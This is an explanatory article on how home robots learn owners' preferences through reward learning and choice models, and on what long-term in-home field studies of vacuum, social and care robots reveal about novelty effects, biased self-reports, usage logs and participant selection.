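# What in-home robot deployments reveal about learning preferences outside the lab

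## What does a robot assume when it learns what people want?

Home robots include the familiar vacuum cleaners, social robots that talk, remind and entertain, and care robots that help older or disabled people with daily tasks. Two owners of the same robot can want different things from it. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) gives the example of a wheeled robot that looks for lost objects. Someone who has kept dogs for years may like it to wander as if following a scent and bark when it finds the keys, while someone used to smart devices may prefer that it scan the room methodically and chime. No factory setting suits both, and hardly any owners can write down their preferences in a form a robot can use. Researchers therefore build robots that estimate those preferences from what owners say and do.

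Engineers developed methods for learning people's preferences mostly in laboratories and simulators, typically with people who judged video clips or handled a robot for a few hours at most. In a home, the robot stays for months or years, its novelty wears off, several people share it, and some of them move furniture to accommodate it. Researchers have recorded much of this in field studies, where people use the robot in their own homes. Only a few of the robots in those studies learned anything about their owners, so any lesson for a learning robot is an inference from how people behaved around one that was not learning. To judge that inference, readers need to know something about how the learning works and what its designers assume.

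### From choices to a reward function

A reward function is a rule that scores each possible behaviour of the robot, with higher scores for behaviour that people want more. Planning software or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher total) can then find behaviour that scores well. Writing the rule by hand is harder. For example, a vacuum robot that earned a point per gram of dirt collected could score very well by emptying its bin on the carpet and vacuuming up the same dirt again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses a household robot as one example of a task for which a suitable rule is hard to specify.

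Preference-based reward learning estimates the reward function from people's choices, rankings, corrections or other reactions, so that nobody has to write it. In its plainest form it runs in a loop:

1. The robot shows a person two behaviours, live or on video.
2. The person picks one, and the system records the choice.
3. A fitting program adjusts the reward function until it predicts the recorded choices as well as it can.
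4. The robot acts so as to score highly under the adjusted function.
5. The new behaviour supplies new pairs, and the questions start again.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this loop work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. Feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions was enough, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. Much current work still uses the same scheme. However, the setting had little in common with a home, because the contractors were paid to judge whether somebody else's task was going well and did not have to live with the result.

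Fitting a reward to answers takes a choice model, which is the assumed link between what a person wants and what the person chooses, including how often they err. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For two behaviours A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Predictions depend only on the gap between the two options' rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes none of them. With a gap of 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. With a gap of 1, they pick the better option about 73% of the time, with a gap of 2 about 88%, and with a gap of 5 more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues thought people were less reliable than that last figure implies, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however large the gap.

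They represented the reward itself with a neural network. Research on robots that learn from one person at a time has far fewer answers to work with, and often uses something simpler, a linear reward:

R = w · features

The features are measurable properties of a behaviour, such as how long it takes or how close the arm passes to a laptop. The weights w represent how much the person cares about each feature, and the reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and gives the example of an owner who would accept slightly untidy folds to have the laundry done faster. That owner has a large weight on speed and a small one on neatness. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also uses this form, and defends it on the ground that the features can be arbitrarily complicated. That is fair, but somebody still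 has to find the features. If none of them measures whether the robot wakes the baby, no set of weights can express the owner's objection to it.

### Morning or evening

Suppose a vacuum robot can clean at ten in the morning, when the flat is empty, or at eight in the evening, after supper. Two features describe each run: the hours of noise while someone is at home, and whether the floor is free of supper crumbs at bedtime. Both are 0 for the morning run and 1 for the evening run. The owner's weights are −1 for noise and +2 for the clean floor, so the morning run has a reward of 0 and the evening run has a reward of −1 + 2 = 1. Given that gap of 1, the model predicts that the owner will pick the evening run about 73% of the time. It counts the other 27% of choices as errors because it treats the owner's weights as fixed.

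The robot does not know those weights at first. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the +2 for a clean floor is settled and the weight on noise is −1, −2 or −3, each with probability one third. The evening run is then better by 1, equal, or worse by 1, and the predicted probability that the person chooses it is 73%, 50% or 27%, respectively.

Now the owner picks the evening run. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate weight by the probability of that choice under that weight, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probabilities become 49% for −1, 33% for −2 and 18% for −3, and the average estimate of the gap rises from 0 to 0.31. A second evening choice raises −1 to 62% and the estimated gap to 0.54. If the second choice is the morning run instead, the estimate returns to exactly 0, and −2, the weight of an owner who does not mind either way, becomes slightly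 more probable than the others.

An active preference query is a question that the system selects because the answer should narrow down the weights as much as possible. If the robot had offered two equally noisy evening runs, one of which missed the crumbs, the answer would not have narrowed down the weights, because all three candidates would have predicted the same choice. Tung and colleagues' system selects the surroundings as well as the pair of behaviours. It sets up a scene, generates two behaviours in it, asks which the person prefers, and updates the weights, repeating this until it has asked a fixed number of questions.

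Dennler, Shi and colleagues show geometrically that when a robot selects questions this way, the person sees no progress just as the robot's estimate is becoming accurate. The most informative options are ones that the current estimate scores equally, and as the estimate approaches what the person wants, the options it scores equally are mediocre ones. Their method gives up some information to show people visible improvement, and people preferred it when teaching a robot arm to hand over objects or a small social robot to gesture. Mediocre options reduce people's goodwill somewhat in a laboratory, but at home they may lead the person to skip the next question.

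"Which is better?" can also be a poor question, since it has no obvious answer when one run is quieter and the other cleaner. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities they were comparing, such as speed or carefulness, and choose separately on each. They kept the Bradley-Terry fit and applied it to each quality. On six tasks, four of them with a real robot arm doing chores such as folding shorts and plating toast, this method outperformed training on overall choices or on success and failure alone by 38 percentage points.

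### Signals other than answers

Nobody wants a quiz from the vacuum cleaner every night, and people give a robot plenty of other evidence.

A ranking of several behaviours gives more information than a single choice, since ranking four behaviours yields six pairwise comparisons. In a demonstration, the person does the task or steers the robot through it, and the system looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

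Physical corrections are pushes and pulls on a moving robot. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned each of 876 corrections from 120 people into two kinds of comparison. For the first, they assumed that the corrected path was better than the path it replaced. For the second, they assumed that the robot's behaviour had been losing value in the moments before the person stepped in. The first kind worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal, and the second was good for forecasting corrections, which suggests that the timing of a correction is useful evidence along with the direction of the push.

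Spoken feedback, such as "not in the bedroom", rules out a set of behaviours at once if the robot can work out which behaviours the words cover.

Robots can also learn from implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a system treats as evidence of preference although nobody gave it as an answer, such as how often the owner uses the robot, when they switch it off and which chairs they move. This feedback takes no extra effort from the owner, but it is hard to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues consider emergency stops too rare, and too limited in the information they provide, to learn a reward from on their own. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić collected richer feedback by having 25 people browse thousands of sounds, videos and head movements for a small robot and logging which ones they tried and which they passed over. Features that the system learned from this browsing worked better for 42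 other people than features learned from the sounds, videos and movements alone.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought nearly all of these signals under one formula. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes roughly in line with the reward. The set may be in plain view, like two clips on a screen, or only implied, like the off switch that someone could have pressed and left alone. A designer who wants to use a signal has to settle which options the person had, and which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of a choice c is then

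P(c) = exp(β · R(c)) / (the sum of exp(β · R(c′)) over every option c′ in the set)

R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, or the average reward if it stands for several. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they always pick it. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

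| Signal | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | The behaviours themselves |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | The route itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Spoken feedback | Every instruction the robot can interpret | All behaviours that fit the words, equally likely |
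| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Stopping there and standing still, or finishing the plan |
| State of the home | Every state the home could have been in | The past human activity that leads to that state |

When an owner switches off a robot vacuum ten minutes into an evening run, the formula compares ten minutes of cleaning followed by silence with the full run the owner could have allowed. The weights then shift against whatever the rest of the run would have brought, especially noise. That inference is sound if the owner was bothered by the noise, but they may have only wanted to answer the phone. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get an implied set of options wrong because nobody observes it, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Mistakes matter more in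 a robot with strong arms, because a learned preference also affects how hard it pushes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery, treats a wrong preference in such a machine as a possible safety problem.

The formula also lets a system combine different signals into one estimate by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid if the signals are independent of each other given the reward. Jeon and colleagues also treat the kind of signal as a choice, since an owner who reached for the switch also decided against saying "not so close to the cot".

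### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for time, who gives the feedback, or the physical home. This does little harm during an hour in a laboratory, but over a year in a home, the designer is assuming that the person's wishes are stable, that early data represent later behavior, that all the feedback comes from one person, and that neither the home nor the person's choice of whether to give feedback changes in response to the robot.

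The multiplication assumes that preferences are stable, because it gives the same result in any order. An answer from the first day counts as much as one from last night. Suppose the owner in the example gives ten evening answers in January and ten morning answers in June. The model then assigns a probability of about 85% to the weight for an owner who does not mind either way, although this owner may have minded every day. The model can only treat preference drift, a lasting change in what a person wants from the robot, as error. Kaufmann and colleagues say that preference learning methods typically assume inherent, stable preferences, but they cite psychological evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, so that it varies with how and when they are asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same criticism of alignment methods in general. Some learners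 already allow for change, including the one Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*.

Early data can be misleading even when people's preferences don't change. In the first weeks, people may run a robot because it is new, a novelty effect that fades as they get used to it. They also press buttons to find out what it can do, and they haven't yet learned to use it well. A system that asks a fixed number of questions on delivery and then stops would get all its evidence from this period. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of part of this problem. It drops the standard assumption that the person already acts almost optimally, and studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still improving. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases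 no guarantee is possible.

A robot may also assume that all its feedback comes from one person, but a vacuum robot's off switch does not record who pressed it. Suppose two people share a flat, one always chooses the evening and the other always the morning, and the first gives seven of the ten answers. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.85 in favour of the evening, a mild preference that neither person has. A single reward function fitted to several people's feedback as if it came from one person is called a pooled reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that most studies in their field treat all answers as coming from a single source, and that those with several users typically still merge them into one policy. Their own method, which they tested on simulated walking and running machines, keeps several rewards. It starts from data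 that already state which user gave each label, which a household robot may not have.

The assumption about adaptation is the least visible, partly because it covers two things, one of which is the home. In the table, learning from the state of the home means treating a tidy room as the work of people who wanted it that way before any robot arrived. Once a robot is there, people may put chairs up on a dining table only because the robot gets stuck under them. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) say that other methods for learning from corrections look only at what people do to the robot. Their own system also learns from objects that a person moves. This relaxes the assumption only in part, because the edits are deliberate lessons, the researchers made them themselves in a virtual scene, and they have not yet studied how people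 choose between correcting the robot and correcting the room.

The formula also leaves out the choice to respond at all, because it starts from a response that someone has already given. Wang and Fitzgerald partly address this by learning from when a person intervenes, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers a model in which the machine's behaviour can change what people want. Neither covers an owner who stopped correcting the robot because corrections never helped, and who leaves the same record as an owner with no complaints.

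## How have robots been studied in homes, and what can those studies show?

A researcher has to visit the home and ask whether an owner is contented or has given up. Researchers have studied robot vacuum cleaners, social robots and care robots this way, over periods from a few days to several years. Different researchers questioned different people and recorded different things, which affects how much a designer can rely on their results when building a robot that learns.

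### The main studies

Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009), in *Robots in the Wild*, gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a household robot, and followed them for six months. They visited each home a week before delivery, on delivery day, and about two weeks, two months and six months later. One household dropped out after the fourth visit, leaving a total of 149 visits. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) uses the same visits to describe in more detail how the robot became part of people's routines, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

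Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, repeated much of this design in nine households around Lausanne. The households also kept paper diaries noting who did each cleaning job, where, with what tool and for how long. The diaries recorded 634 cleaning tasks, of which 193 involved the robot and 65 the ordinary vacuum cleaner. A result that both teams found in different countries carries more weight than one found by either team alone. However, Fink's team sorted its observations under the headings of Sung's framework, which may make the two accounts look more alike than they are.

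De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, placed 70 robots in homes for six months and collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning them. The robot was Karotz, a rabbit-shaped device 30 centimetres high that reads out news, weather and reminders and plays the radio. It spoke no Dutch, so the people they interviewed had to use English or German. In another 2017 paper, *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, the same team analysed 97 interviews with 21 people, held at six points from two weeks before delivery to six months after it.

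They concluded that people's experiences largely followed the six phases of acceptance they had proposed. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because some of their questions depended on the phase they expected people to have reached, and they based their coding scheme partly on the same phases. A second coder agreed well with the first (kappa 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but that only shows that two people could apply the scheme consistently.

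Hobbit is a much larger machine, a wheeled care robot with a touch screen and an arm for picking things up from the floor. Vincze and Bajones, in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, report on trials with 18 older people. The trials totaled 371 days across 18 homes, or about three weeks in each. Frennert, Eftring and Östlund (2017), in *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes*, describe the Swedish part of these trials, with seven women aged 76 to 90 who lived alone. Their seven homes are among the 18, but the researchers there also sat with the women and watched what they did.

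Two other studies cover longer periods. Ostrowski and colleagues had older adults host a social robot for one to twelve months. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) went back to families who had hosted a reading robot for a preschool child in 2021. They reached 19 of the original 20 families, whose children were by then seven to ten years old.

| Study | Robot | Homes | People | Duration | Measures | Who answered |
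|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues | Roomba | 30, Atlanta area | 48 adults and their children | Six months | Interviews, ratings, floor plans, activity checklists | Mainly the adults, who gave ratings separately |
| Fink and colleagues | Roomba | 9, Lausanne area | 15 adults, 15 children | Six months | Interviews, ratings, cleaning diaries | Household members together |
| De Graaf and colleagues | Karotz | 70 | 21 people in the interviews | Up to six months | Questionnaires, interviews | In interviews, one person per household |
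| Vincze and Bajones | Hobbit | 18 in Austria, Greece and Sweden | 18 older users | 371 days in total | Interviews, questionnaires, usage logs | The older user, with others asked once at the end |
| Frennert and colleagues | Hobbit | 7 of those 18 | 7 women | Three weeks each | Interviews, diaries, observation | The women themselves |
| Zhao and McEwen | Reading robot | 19 | Families with a child aged 7 to 10 | Several months in 2021, revisited in 2025 | Interviews | Families |

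### What people can say about their own use

Interviews give researchers people's reasons, which a robot's records cannot supply, but they are a poor way to establish what people did. By the two-month visit, participants in Sung and colleagues' study struggled to describe how they used the robot vacuum. They had to recall two months instead of two weeks, and they had stopped thinking about the robot. One woman said she kept no more track of the Roomba than of her refrigerator or microwave.

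This would be a problem for a learning robot, since the habits that matter most over a year are the ones people find hardest to describe. Someone who cannot recall when they usually run the robot may also struggle to tell it when they would like it to run. Asking about a specific run soon after it ends would probably work better, although none of these studies tested that.

Some people described what they thought they should have done. One household had run its Roomba only a couple of times in two months. When Sung and colleagues asked why, the members said they had judged it unfairly and should have used it more. The researchers noticed that other light users also tended to report using the robot but gave little detail. For the last visit, they therefore devised indirect checks, asking people when the robot made a sound and having them tick off the maintenance jobs they had done. Most users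 could describe the start, stop and low-battery sounds, but some did not know the robot made any.

Guilty answers are a problem for the choice model as well as for interviewers. The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, but only random ones around the person's real preference. Suppose a household would slightly rather leave the robot off, with a reward gap of −1. Under the model, it should favour running the robot 27% of the time. If guilt adds 2 to the gap whenever somebody asks, the household will favour running the robot 73% of the time. After a hundred questions, the system will estimate a gap of about +1, which is the right size but has the wrong sign, and the estimate will have less uncertainty than it did after ten. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers would not help either, because guilt biases the answers in one direction.

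Diaries shorten the time between doing something and reporting it, if people keep them. Sung and colleagues first asked households to record their use with a disposable camera or a scrapbook. They gave this up after four households, in which only one person had kept any record, using their own diary. Inviting participants to send an email when something unusual happened worked better, and seven did so. These emails are a good way to learn about accidents and new names for the robot, but not about routine use.

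Fink and colleagues got much fuller records, perhaps because they asked for them only during limited periods, such as the ten days before each of the last two visits. Even so, of the 193 tasks involving the robot, only 178 had a usable entry for who ran it and 141 for how long. The researchers also suspected that the diary led people to clean more by making them think about cleaning. In Frennert and colleagues' trial, four of the seven women wrote in their diaries every few days, two wrote only a few times, and one could not keep a diary because of poor eyesight.

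Floor plans can record where people use a robot, which they rarely put into words. Before delivery, each household in the Atlanta study drew its home and coloured in the areas where it expected to run the robot. At later visits, members coloured in where they had run it. Sung and colleagues report that every household first marked the whole indoor area, but six months later one had narrowed this to the busiest rooms, such as the living room and kitchen. The plan was essential in another home, where the family used the robot most upstairs but did not want researchers there.

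The second drawing is still a report from memory, and it does not show how often the robot ran in a room or why it stayed out of the others. A learning robot could mistake a map of the rooms it has cleaned for a map of where people want it. An unmarked bedroom could mean that its owner dislikes the noise, or just that the robot cannot get over the door sill.

### Ratings, and who is listening

Ratings can be hard to compare over time, even when researchers ask the same person the same question at every visit. Fink and colleagues had people rate the robot from 1 to 7 on qualities such as usefulness, fun and intelligence at all five visits. They had to discard every rating of emotional attachment because the two interviewers had explained the term differently and the scores depended on who was asking. Two coders also had to agree on whether a mark on the paper meant 5.4 or 5.5, a level of precision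 that means little with only 15 valid raters.

Raters can also interpret the same heading differently. Some of Fink's participants judged the robot's intelligence by whether it avoided obstacles and stairs, others by whether it noticed dirt. A low score from one person and a high score from another may therefore not reflect a disagreement. With the linear reward, a system can't tell from a single "intelligence" score which feature to adjust. Letting people name the qualities themselves, as Torne and colleagues did, would only partly help, because two people can use the same name for different things.

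People may also rate a robot differently when others are present. In the Lausanne study, household members rated the robot in front of each other, including children in front of their parents, and the researchers warned that this could have biased the scores. A child may copy a parent, and a spouse who argued for joining the study may be reluctant to give a low rating. If a learning robot multiplied the probabilities of such ratings as if they were independent, it would count a copied opinion twice. Sung and colleagues took ratings from each head of the household separately, because earlier work had shown that members of one home can form different opinions.

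Group interviews have an advantage when the question is about facts. Sung and colleagues found that people interviewed together commented on whether a spouse's or child's answer was true. Having family present can therefore make an account of what happened more accurate, but it can also distort what people say they think. Researchers have to decide which kind of information they need, and so do designers of robots that ask questions in the living room.

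De Graaf and colleagues avoided the audience by interviewing one representative of each household, who spoke mainly about their own experience but also answered some questions about what the others thought. A household can therefore seem to agree because only one person was interviewed. A system that learns only from whoever installed its app would likewise miss disagreement within the household.

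### What logs add, and what they leave out

Neither team that studied the Roomba recorded its use automatically. Sung and colleagues wanted people to have the product exactly as sold, and some participants told them that they would find logging invasive. When one participant's Roomba broke down and the researchers asked her to try fixing it first, she accused them of handing out robots "preprogrammed to fail", which convinced them that modifying the robots could have caused serious trouble. Both studies' findings about how often people ran the robot are therefore based on what people said or wrote down and what the researchers saw during visits.

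Hobbit kept a continuous log, which helped explain a problem that users reported in the Swedish homes. Most of the women told Frennert and colleagues that the robot's reminders and its patrols of the home worked only occasionally. The log showed that they had often pressed a "rest" button, which the designers had intended for when a user went out or to bed. The women pressed it to send the robot to its charger, but this also silenced reminders that they still wanted. On its own, the log could easily have suggested that they didn't want the reminders.

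Someone who had only the interviews would have concluded that the robot was unreliable. A learning system given only the logs would probably have inferred that the women did not want reminders, because the designers and the women meant different things by the same button. More button presses would not have corrected this mistake, since the system would have treated each one as further evidence that the women did not want reminders.

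Logs also don't record why someone used a robot. When the women were alone, they mostly went back to their usual routines, and they tried the robot every day or every few days because they thought the trial required it. They mainly used it to show visitors what it could do. A learning robot that treated use as implicit feedback would count use prompted by the researchers and guests as evidence that the women liked what it did.

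It is hard to tell how often participants use a robot because they feel obliged to. At the end of the Atlanta study, Sung and colleagues asked people whether they had felt obliged to use the Roomba, and all said no. This is weak evidence because the researchers asking had supplied the robots. More convincingly, one participant left hers unused for the first four months and said she felt comfortable doing so.

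### Who takes part

Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, give the widest view of the field. They searched seven databases for studies in which people used a social robot for health or care in a real home, screened the titles and abstracts of 4,244 articles, and kept 39. Their review covers Hobbit but not vacuum cleaners, toys or robots that help with homework. The studies lasted from two days to four years and had from one to 220 participants. All took place in high-income countries except two in China. Thirty-seven concerned people aged 50 or over, and on average two thirds of the participants were women.

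Even research on robots for older people mostly takes place outside private homes. In *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness*, a 2022 review of social robots for this age group, only 8 of 33 studies took place in private households and 17 in long-term care facilities. Among the home studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, 16 involved older people living alone and 8 involved people living with family, partners, roommates or pets. Shared homes, where a pooled reward would cause the most trouble, are thus where there is the least evidence.

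The reviewers judged most of the studies to be of reasonable quality, with 30 of the 39 meeting at least three of five criteria, but researchers often did not report how many people had declined to take part, or why. Only five studies were randomised trials. The reviewers also found five studies in which taking part in research helped encourage people to use the robot, which suggests that the Swedish women's sense of duty was not unusual.

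All the main studies relied on volunteers, and some researchers also screened the volunteers or their homes. In Atlanta, 46 of the 48 adults had a college or graduate degree, and about half of the households earned more than $100,000 a year. Fink and colleagues avoided giving robots to people who had no interest in having one, and say their results therefore cannot be generalised. Frennert and colleagues received 28 responses to their call for volunteers, visited potential participants, and checked whether each home was suitable for the robot. The most cluttered flats were presumably the least likely to get one, although a robot would have the most to learn there.

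Volunteers are probably more patient with a robot than other people would be, so these studies are a poor guide to how many households would keep one. They are more useful for learning what goes wrong, because a fault that makes an enthusiast lose patience will probably do the same to a sceptic. Fink and colleagues were surprised that only three of their nine households kept using the robot long term, since all nine had been interested at the start.

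With so few homes, even that proportion is very uncertain. If the nine homes had been a random sample, three out of nine would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 65% for the true share. With the same share among 70 homes, the interval would be about 23% to 45%. A larger sample of volunteers would still be biased toward enthusiasts.

The robots were also free, at least for as long as the study lasted. De Graaf and colleagues point out that their participants faced no purchase decision and ran little risk, so their motives will differ from those of people who buy a robot. This could bias the results in either direction. Free robots reach homes that would never have bought one, which should lead to more abandonment, but they also cost nothing to keep. In Lausanne, the four households that used the Roomba only now and then all said they would not buy one but wanted to keep theirs.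 Keeping a free robot shows only that a household values it more than the space it takes up. Zhao and McEwen found that 18 of 19 families still had the reading robot four years later, but that finding alone doesn't safely support a stronger conclusion about its usefulness. Their interviews do give other reasons for keeping it.

Long studies have a further selection problem, because people leave. De Graaf and colleagues interviewed 21 people at the start and seven at six months. They note that the people who had rejected the robot were gone by the later interviews, and those who remained were more positive about its benefits. Suppose that 14 people rate a robot 3 out of 7 throughout a study and seven people rate it 6. If the first group leaves, the average rises from 4 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that fitted a reward function to data from its active users would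 have the same problem, and would learn least about the people who left because it had served them poorly.

### What a home shows that a laboratory cannot

Despite these weaknesses, home studies can answer some questions that laboratory studies can't. In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing and measure the effect, whereas in a home the robot's faults, the visitors, the season and the researchers' own visits can all affect the results at once. But a laboratory session removes some of the options people have at home, including ignoring the robot.

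Vincze and Bajones deliberately let Hobbit's users do whatever they liked with the robot, whereas earlier trials of large robots had often given people daily tasks or used a model home. They found that this produced different results from studies with set tasks. The difference is fundamental for reward learning, because a person who has to choose between two behaviours shows which one they prefer, but not whether they want either.

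The objects people already own also matter. One of the Swedish women showed Frennert and colleagues how she used the robot to pick up her glasses case. She put the case on the floor, pressed the button, stood two metres away and pointed. The robot announced that it had found the object, moved closer, and then reported that it could not detect one. She moved the case to where the robot seemed to be looking, waited another minute, sent the robot back to its charger and picked up the case with her own gripping tool. Most of the women had such a tool. A reward function fitted to comparisons between two ways for the robot to pick something up would not have captured her preference for using her own tool over both.

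The same project allows a rough comparison between the laboratory and the home, although the prototypes and participants were different. Older people who tried Hobbit's first prototype in a usability laboratory praised the idea of having all their media in one place. The women who lived with a later prototype said the same in interviews, but researchers saw them mostly using their ordinary televisions and computers. They also complained about the noise of the cooling fan and the robot's light and heat, complaints that had not come up in the laboratory. Noise that people can tolerate for an hour may be a serious nuisance in a small flat at night, and a short laboratory session would not reveal this.

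Some of the differences are physical. Vincze and Bajones measured doorways 70 centimetres wide in Swedish homes, for a robot 56 centimetres wide, and they had to lay rubber ramps over thresholds. They argue that laboratories, care facilities and specially prepared homes do not raise such problems. A robot that learns only in those places would have no data on how people behave when it gets stuck in the hall, or on which requests they drop because it cannot reach the bedroom.

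## How long does the novelty of a home robot last?

Most of the visible novelty of a robot vacuum wears off within about two months. By then people play with it less, run it less, and have either found a routine or begun to lose interest. Their opinions can take longer to settle. In the Lausanne study, most ratings were still falling at six months.

### The first two months

Sung and colleagues had 48 adults rate the Roomba on a scale from 1 to 7 just before and just after running it for the first time. The average overall impression rose from 4.58 to 5.00. Ratings of intelligence, entertainment value and emotional attachment rose by similar amounts. Ratings of usefulness for cleaning and ease of use rose only about half as much, and those increases could easily have been due to chance. After 15 minutes with the robot, people mainly found it livelier and more fun than they had expected.

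Over the next two weeks, 19 of the 30 households talked to the robot, 18 showed it to visitors or relatives, and 13 gave it a name. Some people ran it on the porch or inside a van. One family took it on holiday and put it on a pool table to watch it hit the balls. Participants said that for about a month they ran it more often than cleaning required.

The activity checklists show the novelty fading. Most households ticked "watch it for fun" at two weeks, but hardly any did at six months. One household had done 10 of the 11 listed activities by the two-week visit and ticked nothing at the last visit, not even cleaning. Children who had excitedly switched the robot on at two weeks had stopped by two months. The University of Amsterdam's *Social robots and children* (2022) reports a similar conclusion from Chiara de Jong's doctoral research, that children's initial enthusiasm for social robots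 cannot be expected to last. Talking to the Roomba lasted longer than most of the play, with 12 households still doing it at six months.

Sung and colleagues saw little change between two and six months in how often households ran the robot or who ran it. Fink and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Lausanne, where most households were using the robot less after two months and describing it as "just another cleaning tool". The three that kept using it had found their routine at about that point.

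Some households took longer. One household in Atlanta was still experimenting with the remote control and scheduling function at two months, and another didn't use its Roomba regularly until the fifth month, after taking it to a cottage. A robot can also become new again for one member of a household. Two months after the study ended, a family wrote to say that their baby had learned to crawl and now went straight to the Roomba to sit on it.

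The evidence for the two-month figure is weaker than the agreement between studies suggests. Sung's team visited at two weeks and then at two months, so they could not distinguish a household that settled into a routine in week four from one that did so in week eight. They chose two months partly because research in a school had suggested that people's interactions with a robot become routine by then. Fink's team used the same schedule, and de Graaf's team based theirs on both. "About two months" is therefore best read as "between two weeks and two months", at least for vacuum cleaners.

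De Graaf and colleagues also visited at one month in their study of a talking rabbit robot. To describe the phases of acceptance, they sorted what people said in interviews by the kind of experience it described. Exploring the robot made up 21% of these experiences at two weeks, 15% at one month, 7% at two months and 1% at six months. Over the same interviews, remarks about having got used to it rose from 2% to 13%, 21% and 22%. Regular routines hardly came up before the two-month interview, when they made up 10%.

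De Graaf and colleagues put the end of the novelty at about two months, but found that most people had not settled into sustained use by then. They conclude that losing the novelty and forming a habit are separate processes. In the research on everyday habits that they cite, people took 66 days on average to establish a new behaviour, from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee. A household may therefore stop playing with the robot before it has a settled way of using it. A learning robot that collected its data at two months could easily treat behaviour from this interim period as the long-term pattern.

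Other preferences settle much faster. In *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study*, Walters, Oskoei and colleagues measured how close people wanted a robot to come. Most of the adjustment happened in the first two sessions. Preferred distances then stayed fairly steady for four weeks, except for short periods when some participants wanted the robot further away, apparently after it malfunctioned. So a care robot might learn a comfortable distance within days, while a vacuum robot would need months to learn how often to clean.

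### Do ratings recover?

Fink's participants rated their robot at every visit, and these were the averages:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Before seeing it | After first use | Two weeks | Two months | Six months | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| Impact on the household | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Intelligence | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.09 |
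| Ease of use | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 0.08 |
| Fun | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.59 |
| Overall impression | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the probability of seeing differences at least this large if nothing had changed. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the change in perceived impact is significant, the fall in usefulness is borderline, and the fall in overall impression is not significant. Even the first two are weak evidence, because testing six ratings makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. A standard correction for this would lower the threshold to about 0.008. Still, the fall in usefulness fits the fact that most households were running the robot less.

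The rating for fun in this table ended slightly higher than it began, even though it is the one most likely to be expected to fall as the novelty wears off. People did lose the hope that the robot would change anything at home. Some of what researchers call a novelty effect may therefore be optimism that people have not yet had the chance to test.

The usefulness ratings also grew further apart, which the averages don't show. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.0 just after first use and 1.9 at both two and six months. Early enthusiasm was a poor predictor of lasting use. Before they had seen the robot, people in the three households that later adopted it gave it an average overall rating of 4.5, while people in the two that later rejected it gave it 5.7. Five households are far too few to show that high expectations cause rejection.

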